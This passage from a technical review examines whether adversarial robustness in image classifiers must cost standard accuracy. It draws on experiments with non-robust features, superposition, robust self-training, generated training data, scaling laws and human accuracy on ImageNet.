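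### Robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10

The Tsipras task contains weak features that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built two new training sets from CIFAR-10 to test whether real images contain such features (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019).

The robust set was meant to keep only the patterns that a robust network uses:

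1. Train a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image over 1,000 steps until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it much as it does to the original image.
4. Give the result the original image's label.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores should still come from the randomly chosen starting image, so it should be unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network in the ordinary way on these altered images and tested it on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

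| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made ordinarily trained networks fairly robust, though much less robust than adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. However, the robust set still depends on adversarial training, because its images carry information from a network trained that way. The researchers compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They got the same results with networks of a different design, which suggests that the images do not merely encode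 the first network's weights.

The non-robust set is more striking. For each image, the researchers chose a wrong class and attacked an ordinary network until it gave that answer, keeping the change within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They then relabelled the image with the wrong class. A picture of a dog, imperceptibly altered so that the network called it a cat, went into the training set as "cat". To a person, the set looks mislabelled. New networks trained on it nevertheless classified many unaltered test images correctly:

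| How the wrong class was chosen | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. In the next-class version, the visible object also predicts the label, but the label is wrong, since every dog is labelled as the class after dogs. A network that learned this rule would do worse than chance on the correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, the trained network followed the visible rule on only 16.2% of test images and gave the correct label on 43.7%, so it had relied more on the hidden patterns. When the researchers used a robust network to make the next-class set, the result reversed, with 5.8% of test images labelled correctly and 65.5% labelled according to the visible rule.

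This experiment is the best direct evidence that photographs contain non-robust features, as the Tsipras theorem assumes. The theorem also requires that robust features alone leave some labels uncertain, which the experiment does not test. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task in which ordinary training relies on a non-robust feature even though another classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Non-robust features can therefore exist even when robustness does not inherently reduce accuracy.

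### Replies to the experiment

The journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the attacks might add faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the target class. When the wrong class is chosen at random, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so even a faint trace could help the network. Goh estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy on a random-label set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, pointed to the next-class set, where a faint trace of the target class would have to outweigh a fully visible object of another class.

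Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. His attack pushes one network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on the same data, at the right answer. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the target network on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, but the altered images fooled a newly trained network in the same way only 0.8% of the time. The figure for a standard attack was 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of image:

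| Attack used to make the training set | Correct on the original test set | Followed the visible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's examples. In this version of the experiment, the visible rule outweighed the hidden patterns even with the standard attack. With ℓ2 attacks, the hidden patterns were narrowly stronger, by 33.2% to 27.3%. The strength of the hidden patterns relative to the visible object thus depends on the attack.

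Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. Each picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. When a standard 18-layer network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early gave a robust network without reducing accuracy on the underlying task.

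Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing faults in training would not remove every adversarial example. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that other networks learn nothing from them, which fits their explanation of transfer. If separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features from the data, an attack on those features should fool all of them.

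Removing faults specific to one network need not lower its accuracy, and might even raise it. But if the network stops using patterns that predict the label, its accuracy will fall unless it can replace them with robust evidence.

### Features that share space inside a network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from the way networks represent features such as "fur" or "wheel". A layer with n units can hold at most n features whose directions are all at right angles to one another. Networks appear to fit in many more by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap does little harm when few features are active at once. But if a feature picks up a tenth of the activity of each of fifty others, an attacker who raises all fifty by 0.1 raises that feature by 0.5.

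Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, affects adversarial vulnerability. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructs them. It packs in more features when each is rarely active. Its vulnerability generally rose as it packed in more features, but dipped when pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and in one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also finds that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples in artificial settings. It adds that networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which would explain why an attack designed for one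 network can work on another.

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate a layer's activity into distinct features. The autoencoders worked better on ImageNet networks trained against larger attacks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary image network, a multi-step attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. But these experiments cannot show how much of a real network's vulnerability superposition causes, because nobody can yet change the amount of superposition directly.

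On the superposition account, the hidden patterns in the non-robust set are combinations of useful features that happen to interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis think the tradeoff is unavoidable if superposition is the main cause, because a network without superposition can represent fewer features. However, the tradeoff would then depend on network size rather than being inherent, since a larger network could represent the same features with less interference.

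### Images that only one of two networks gets right

Non-robust features can also mislead an ordinary network when nobody attacks it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared two 50-layer networks of the same design on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, one trained ordinarily and the other adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Without any attack, the images divide as follows:

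| Which network is right | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the standard network | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the robust network | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

The standard network's accuracy is the sum of the first two shares, and the robust network's accuracy is the sum of the first and third. The images that both get right cancel out, so

accuracy cost = 10.0% − 4.3% = 5.7 percentage points.

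The accuracy cost is thus a balance of losses and gains, and it grows with the training budget mainly because the losses grow:

| ℓ2 training budget | Only standard right | Only robust right | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 4.6% | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 10.0% | 4.3% | 5.7 points |
| 3 | 16.9% | 3.6% | 13.3 points |

Zhang and colleagues argue that non-robust features help the standard network on the 10.0% of images that only it got right, and mislead it on the 4.3% that only the robust network got right. To test this, they blurred the images with a filter that removes fine detail. The standard network's accuracy rose from zero to 31.8% on the images that only the robust network had got right, and was 85.1% on those that both had got right. A stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only it had got right.

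These results fit the explanation, but part of the pattern would appear whatever the cause. The researchers sorted the images by whether the standard network was right, so its accuracy started at zero on one group and 100% on another. Any alteration that changes the network's answers on borderline images will raise the first figure somewhat and lower the second.

Part of the two shares could also come from ordinary disagreement, since even two standard networks trained from different random starting points make somewhat different mistakes. If, for example, only the first of two such networks were right on 3% of all images, and only the second on another 3%, similar disagreement between the standard and robust networks could explain 3 of the 4.3 points and 3 of the 10.0. The accuracy gap would still be 5.7 points, because subtracting 3 from both shares doesn't change their difference, but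 there would be far fewer images left for misleading features to explain.

Some of the study's other results suggest that chance plays a part. Cropping 2% from the edges of the images and enlarging them again moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the group that only the robust network got right, and moved 873 others in. The groups also depend heavily on the networks. When the groups for two different network designs were combined, typically less than 15% of the images belonged to both. Zhang and colleagues interpret this turnover as evidence that misleading features arise from the interaction between a network and its data rather than from particular bad images. The turnover would also be expected if many of these images were close to a decision boundary.

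Comparing two standard networks would help to separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues do not do this. The case for misleading non-robust features would be much stronger if the filter restored far fewer correct answers on images that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right.

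## What trained models lose in accuracy

The 5.7-point gap that Zhang and colleagues report comes from a single pair of ImageNet networks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel calculates the same gap for 186 robust models across RobustBench's four rankings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into a hundred classes.

### The gap across 186 models

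The size of the gap depends on which ordinary model serves as the reference, so Bunzel uses several. One is the best ordinary model on Papers with Code, a website that ranks published results. This comparison shows how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a robust model instead. Another reference is an ordinary network with the same architecture, which comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training. Where nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, Bunzel uses a related architecture. The table gives the average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points.

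| Dataset and budget | Robust models | All models, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model | All models, against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

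On every dataset, the ten most robust models lose less standard accuracy than the average robust model. Better methods, larger networks and more data have raised standard and robust accuracy together, so these networks do not all lie on one fixed tradeoff curve, where the most robust would lose the most. On ImageNet, the robust models of 2019 had an average standard accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the average for new robust models was 77.4%, and the gap had narrowed to about 14 points.

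Sajjad Amini and colleagues built the most robust model in each ranking in 2024:

| Dataset and budget | Best ordinary model, standard accuracy | Most robust model, standard accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

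Bunzel points out that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so later work may have passed these figures.

### Weak points of the matched comparison

Of the 184 robust models with a matched architecture, 90 have an exact match. The other 94 have a stand-in, which can bias the result in either direction.

Many of the best CIFAR-10 models are WideResNet-70-16 networks, with 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width. Bunzel compares them with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% accuracy. But an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, also smaller than the 70-16, reaches 96.0%. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably do at least as well, so Bunzel's comparison understates the loss in accuracy.

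On CIFAR-100 the stand-ins seem to have caused an error in the other direction. Bunzel puts the most robust model, which has an accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies a stand-in accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably too high. The figure of 14.0 points from exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

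Even when their architectures match exactly, robust and ordinary models can differ in other ways. About a quarter of the robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking used additional training data, while many of the ordinary reference figures come from the papers that first described each architecture. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately uses each network's original training recipe rather than the improved ones released later. Comparing against stronger ordinary models would make the losses larger.

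A gap of this kind cannot show that a tradeoff is inherent, because a ranking includes only classifiers that someone has trained. One network has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, at least under the attacks tried so far. This result sets an upper limit on how much accuracy must be lost to reach that level of robustness, but no lower limit. The same network is far more robust than the one Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 and has 6.3 points higher standard accuracy, so at least 6.3 points of the earlier loss were avoidable.

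Experiments that change only the training method, the data or the network size are more informative. If the loss in accuracy shrinks while the distribution of images stays the same, the distribution did not cause the part that disappeared.

### Correct examples that raise the error

Training on altered images with correct labels can make a model less accurate on ordinary ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen even when a simple linear rule gives the right answer every time.

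A version of their example has inputs with three independent features, which average zero and have standard deviations of 1, 3 and 1. The quantity to predict is

y = x₁ + x₃.

An attacker may add 1 to x₁, add 1 to x₂ and subtract 1 from x₃. This never changes y, so the true rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

The true rule is a weighted sum, and the learner estimates its weights from only one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with y = 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that the learner picks the set with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which is (0, 0, 1). The learned rule omits the contribution of x₁, so its average squared error is 1, the variance of x₁. The attack also changes its output by 1.

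Adversarial training adds the altered input (1, 1, 0), again with y = 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The attack no longer affects the output, because the three changes cancel. But the weight on x₁ is too low by ½ and the weight on x₂ too high by ½, so the average squared error is now

¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5.

The added example shows that the first two weights sum to 1, but not how to divide that total between them. The learner splits it evenly, so it puts weight on x₂, which is irrelevant and varies a lot.

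Raghunathan and colleagues' general theorem gives the change in standard error exactly. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, v the part of the true weights that the added examples reveal, and w the part that remains unknown. Then

error without the added examples − error with them = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is the benefit of learning v and is never negative. The second can be negative, since learning about one combination of features can make the learner's guesses about others worse. In the example the terms are 2.5 and −4, so the error rises by 1.5. If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the second term is zero and the added examples do no harm. They also do no harm if there are enough different examples to determine every weight. The loss of accuracy in this model therefore comes from limited data, and more data would remove it.

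Training on altered examples can also make a fitted curve less accurate. Suppose the true function is a staircase and the learner fits the smoothest curve through a few points. Without altered examples, the curve is nearly straight and stays close to the stairs everywhere. Adding altered copies of each point forces the curve to be flat around that point, which makes it swing far from the staircase between and beyond the points.

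### Robust self-training

Raghunathan and colleagues analyse robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues' method of learning from unlabelled images, as a remedy. In linear problems, the method chooses the robust rule whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of an ordinary model.

In the example, many unlabelled inputs show that x₂ varies three times as much as x₁. Among the weights that fit both labelled examples, (0.9, 0.1, 1) change the ordinary model's predictions least. These weights withstand the attack, with an average squared error of only 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear problems without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model. Its robust error equals its standard error, which is the lowest robust error possible.

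Neural networks have no such guarantee, but the method also helped on CIFAR-10. These networks all have the same architecture, and the last two used the same 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

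The fair comparison for robust self-training, in the last row, is ordinary self-training, because both used the same images. The loss in accuracy was 7.9 points without the unlabelled images and 4.6 points with them. Robust self-training therefore reduces the loss by using more data, but it still requires the extra computation of adversarial training. This experiment does not show what causes the remaining 4.6-point loss.

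Raghunathan and colleagues also varied the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images. The accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew. They suggested that it might vanish with infinite data, though they were extrapolating from at most 50,000 images. They cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the gap widens and then closes as data accumulate if the attacks are weak, but never closes if the attacks are strong enough to change the true answer.

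Training a model to resist some kinds of alteration does not lower its standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who can rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width reduces an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.6% to 0.2%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts gave 95.0% standard accuracy and 73.9% robust accuracy, and robust self-training gave 95.8% and 75.1%. Robustness to a change that occurs naturally in photographs can apparently improve accuracy on unaltered images too.

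### Wrong labels and rare examples

Ordinary networks can fit every label in their training set, including wrong ones, and still do well on test images. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) proves that fitting wrong labels can make a classifier easy to attack.

Suppose that the data fall into 100 equally common clusters, each so tight that an attacker can turn any member into any other, and that 1% of the training labels are wrong. With 100,000 training examples, each cluster contains about ten mislabelled ones, and the chance that some cluster contains none is below 0.5%. A classifier that fits every training label is wrong on each mislabelled example, so the attacker can fool it on every input, even though it may be almost perfect on unaltered ones. This holds for any kind of classifier, and the remedy is not to fit the wrong labels.

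CIFAR-10 pictures are not clustered this tightly. The distances Yang and colleagues measured are too large for an attacker to turn a test picture into a mislabelled training picture. Wrong labels can therefore matter on CIFAR-10 only if fitting them also distorts the network's predictions on other pictures.

Experiments suggest that fitting wrong labels makes networks more vulnerable to attack. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a growing share of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks' error under attack rose sharply, while their error on unaltered images rose much more slowly. In a simpler task, with noisy copies of one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, both errors stayed at zero until the network began to fit the wrong labels. The error under attack then rose quickly, while the error without an attack stayed very low.

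Adversarial training resists wrong labels to some extent. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images and trained one network ordinarily and one adversarially. The ordinary network fitted every label. The adversarially trained network did not fit 997 labels, of which 994 were wrong. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 8,100 of the 60,000 labels were wrong, and the adversarially trained network must still have fitted roughly 7,100 of them.

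The same resistance can lower standard accuracy, because a rare but correctly labelled picture looks much like a mislabelled one. If a training set contains a single photograph of an unusual breed of dog, a network may have to memorise it to recognise similar dogs later. Sanyal and colleagues used existing estimates of how much a network's success on one picture depends on a particular training picture. They found that the training pictures that adversarially trained networks failed to fit were unusually hard to classify without memorising them. Success on the test pictures that these networks got wrong depended unusually heavily on a single training picture.

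This evidence is correlational, and Sanyal and colleagues do not estimate how many points of accuracy the rare pictures account for. If they are right, part of the accuracy loss again comes from having too little data, since a network trained on many pictures of unusual dogs doesn't have to memorise any one of them. They also found that removing wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust.

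### Combining a robust and an ordinary model

A robust network and an ordinary one can also work as a pair. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities that two already trained networks assign to each class:

mixture = (1 − α) × ordinary + α × robust, with α between ½ and 1.

They first replace the ordinary network's probabilities with 1 for its chosen class and 0 for the rest. When the two networks disagree, the robust network is then sure to prevail if its favourite class leads every other class by more than

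(1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.6, this threshold is 0.67. If the robust network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the mixture predicts "cat" whatever the ordinary network predicts. If the robust network gives them 50% and 30%, the ordinary network's output can change the mixture's prediction.

The method works because robust networks usually have a larger lead on attacked images that they classify correctly than on unaltered images that they misclassify. Bai and colleagues widen this difference with a formula that raises large leads and lowers small ones. The formula has three adjustable numbers. Once an attack on a small set of images has supplied the data, a laptop can find good values for them in ten seconds.

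On CIFAR-100, the mixture has 83.08% standard and 41.80% robust accuracy, while the best single robust network at the time had 75.22% and 42.67%. The mixture gains 7.86 points of standard accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy, even against attacks designed for it. Its standard and robust accuracies are 95.19% and 69.71% on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. The ImageNet mixture is 2.7 points more accurate on unaltered pictures than the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, but 3.6 points less accurate under attack.

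Most of the accuracy that a single robust network loses on CIFAR-100 could therefore be kept at the same level of robustness. This would be impossible in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the robust classifier is equally confident about every input, so its confidence can't be used to decide when to defer. The robust evidence seems to be clear in some photographs and weak in others. Accuracy and robustness could still conflict in the photographs where it is weak.

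The additional correct answers come from the ordinary network, so an attacker can still change them. The mixture thus loses less accuracy on unaltered images but has a slightly higher robust error, and it needs more computation because both networks must run on every image. The theory behind the method also assumes that the ordinary network correctly classifies every unaltered image that the robust one does. Zhang and colleagues found exceptions on 4.3% of ImageNet's validation images, though Bai and colleagues report that small violations have only minor effects.

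### New training methods, same data

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial training on images close to a network's decision boundary, where a change less than a tenth of the maximum usually allowed is enough to fool the network. Weakening the alterations to these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable weaker setting raised standard accuracy. Weakening the alterations to the other images greatly reduced robustness.

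The method makes smaller alterations to images near the boundary. It also trains the network to match its output on a blend of two altered versions of a picture to the corresponding blend of its outputs on the unaltered versions. The table compares the method with earlier ones on an 18-layer network with no extra data. The years listed are publication years.

| Method | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 standard | CIFAR-100 robust |
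|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging (2018) | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| Distillation with weight averaging (2021) | 84.06% | 49.82% | 57.17% | 25.66% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% | 56.43% | 27.63% |
| Robust Alignment (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

The 2026 method improves on the 2025 one by less than a point in every column. Compared with weight averaging, which just averages the network's parameters over training, the 2026 method gains about two points of robust accuracy and loses less than one point of standard accuracy.

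Gains on ImageNet have been similarly small. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines learners trained for different goals, raised the standard accuracy of an adversarially trained 50-layer network from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. These methods recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. Because they change neither the data nor the network, their small gains suggest either that the data or the network limits accuracy, or that the methods all share a weakness.

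### Images from generators

Larger gains have come from diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures step by step. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, produced up to 50 million new ones, and used both sets for adversarial training. Every network in this table is a WideResNet-70-16 with a budget of 8/255. The first row is a 2020 result by Gowal and colleagues, and the second is their 2021 result with an older generator.

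| Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 100 million, older generator | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million, newer generator | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million, newer generator | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million, newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

From the first row to the last, standard accuracy rises by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. The networks trained on more images also trained for longer, so the number of images does not explain the whole improvement. One million images from the newer generator helped nearly as much under attack as a hundred million from the older one, so image quality clearly matters, although people cannot tell the two generators' images apart. On CIFAR-100, the best results without outside data rose from 63.56% to 75.22% in standard accuracy and from 34.64% to 42.67% in robust accuracy.

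The generator learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so its pictures add no new information about the classes. The original images must already have contained enough information to train a network with 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy, but earlier methods failed to use it. For CIFAR-10, then, much of what looked like a shortage of data was a weakness of the training method, which generated images overcome with more computation. These results don't establish how much more accuracy a better method could achieve with the same 50,000 images.

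A lack of real data still limits accuracy on other datasets. On TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with smaller images, a WideResNet-28-10 trained without generated images had 51.56% standard and 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised these figures to 53.62% and 23.40%, while a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on photographs outside the training set, which is consistent with robustness requiring more data.

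Diffusion models can also help without generating more training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representation of each image as an additional training signal. Classifiers trained to match these representations improve consistently across datasets.

### How far scale could go

If generated pictures are unlimited, the remaining question is how much more robustness larger networks and longer training can buy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated this by fitting a formula to the results of many training runs on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million pictures from generators of varying quality. For pictures of perfect quality, their formula is

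loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants found by fitting. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. The last, E, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. With poorer pictures, both B and E are larger. The loss combines performance on unaltered and attacked images, and a separate step converts it to robust accuracy.

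According to the formula, as computing increases, the number of parameters and the number of pictures should grow at about the same rate. A hundred times more computing calls for roughly nine times as many parameters and eleven times as many pictures. Previous networks were too large for the amount of data they used. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computing as Wang and Pang's 267-million-parameter network, reached 93.11% standard accuracy and 71.59% robust accuracy, the latter about a point higher than the larger network's.

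The largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Amini and colleagues' record robust accuracy of 75.28% comes from a network of the same design that they modified after training. Between 2023 and 2024, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost five points while standard accuracy stayed between 93% and 94%. Scaling up improved robustness without further reducing standard accuracy, but it did little to close the accuracy gap with ordinary networks.

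Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing. They attribute this ceiling to attacked images that people also no longer recognise as their original class. Getting close to it would take an estimated 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so approaching the ceiling would take nearly a billion times as much computing.

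The formula predicts the next network more reliably than it predicts the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the training runs behind the fit used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. That range covers three orders of magnitude, and the forecast extends more than nine beyond it. A second formula with a different shape gave a similar value for E, but it was based on the same kind of network and the same training method. E would therefore include any error that WideResNets trained with TRADES can never remove, as well as any error that no classifier could avoid. This means the 90% ceiling applies to this way of training and cannot be treated as an inherent limit of the images.

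The estimate is still strong evidence that robustness requires a lot of computation with current methods. Generated data and larger networks reduce both the loss of accuracy and the robust error, but each further point of robustness takes much more computation than the one before. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that a better algorithm could change the constants.

### Models trained on web data

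The ordinary models with the highest ImageNet accuracy are first trained on very large collections of web images. CoCa, the 2022 model that set the 91.0% record, learned to match and caption images before it learned ImageNet's classes. RobustBench lists no additional data for 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel examined. The 12.2-point gap between CoCa and the most robust ImageNet model is therefore partly due to less training data. Comparing networks of the same architecture gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training on ImageNet, which averages 8.5 points.

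Adversarial training on web-scale data would show how much of that loss is statistical, but it would take a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several researchers who think that making large general-purpose models robust through adversarial training may be impractical or even impossible. Bai and colleagues add that robust training is difficult to combine with large models pretrained on another task. Their ImageNet mixture avoids this problem by pairing a robust network with a large ordinary one that was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection than ImageNet, and left unchanged.

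Multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input, learn from web data without adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues gave one of these, OpenAI's GPT-4, the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 test pictures that had fooled their best network. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of them correctly, with no training on the task. If it also recognised all 7,371 attacked pictures that the network had classified correctly, its accuracy on the full set would be 85.31%.

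This figure is not comparable with the robust accuracies in the tables, because the attacks were tailored to the other network rather than to GPT-4. Ordinary networks can also do well on pictures altered to fool a different model, yet fail almost completely when attacked directly. The result shows that many of these pictures still contain enough evidence for another system to recognise the object, but it does not measure GPT-4's own robustness. The multimodal models of late 2026 also differ greatly from the one tested in 2024.

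## How robust people are

A person looking at an adversarially altered photograph of a cat usually still sees a cat, even when the alteration makes an accurate network label it "truck". This is the main reason for thinking that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The argument depends on how accurate and robust people are, and researchers have measured human accuracy much better than human robustness.

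### The argument from human vision

Nakkiran, like Bubeck and colleagues, uses human vision as evidence against World 1, in which no robust classifier exists. People act as classifiers when they look at a picture and name the object in it. If they are accurate, and changes within the budget do not alter their answers, then an accurate and robust classifier exists. Nakkiran rejects World 1 for this reason and studies only the other explanations. Bubeck and colleagues are a little more cautious, noting that people make some errors.

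Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that human vision ignores. People would then resemble the classifier in the researchers' artificial task that uses only the strong feature and is robust but only 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues add that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features and would lose that accuracy when trained to ignore them.

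### Human accuracy on ImageNet

On ImageNet, well-trained people did at least as well as the best networks of 2020. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues had five of their own team learn the thousand classes, using practice tasks with immediate feedback and a 400-page guide to the finer distinctions. The five then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built by closely following the original procedure. Nearly a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one correct label, as when a laptop sits on a desk, so the researchers accepted any correct label.

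| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, lowest to highest | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% |
| Best network, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary 50-layer network | 84.2% | 75.7% |

Three of the five people had seen the test images while preparing the list of correct labels, but they waited six months before taking the test. The most accurate person was not one of these three. People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially on the 118 breeds of dog. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% on both test sets, while the best network scored 95% and 89%.

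Ordinary networks have improved since 2020, but robust ones are probably still less accurate than these five people on unaltered images. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison has a standard accuracy of 78.80% when only one label counts as correct. In Shankar and colleagues' tests, accepting any correct label typically added 8.9 points to a network's score. A similar gain would bring the robust network to about 88%, 4 to 10 points below the five people. If people are also robust, the images themselves don't make that gap unavoidable.

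### Images that fool ordinary networks

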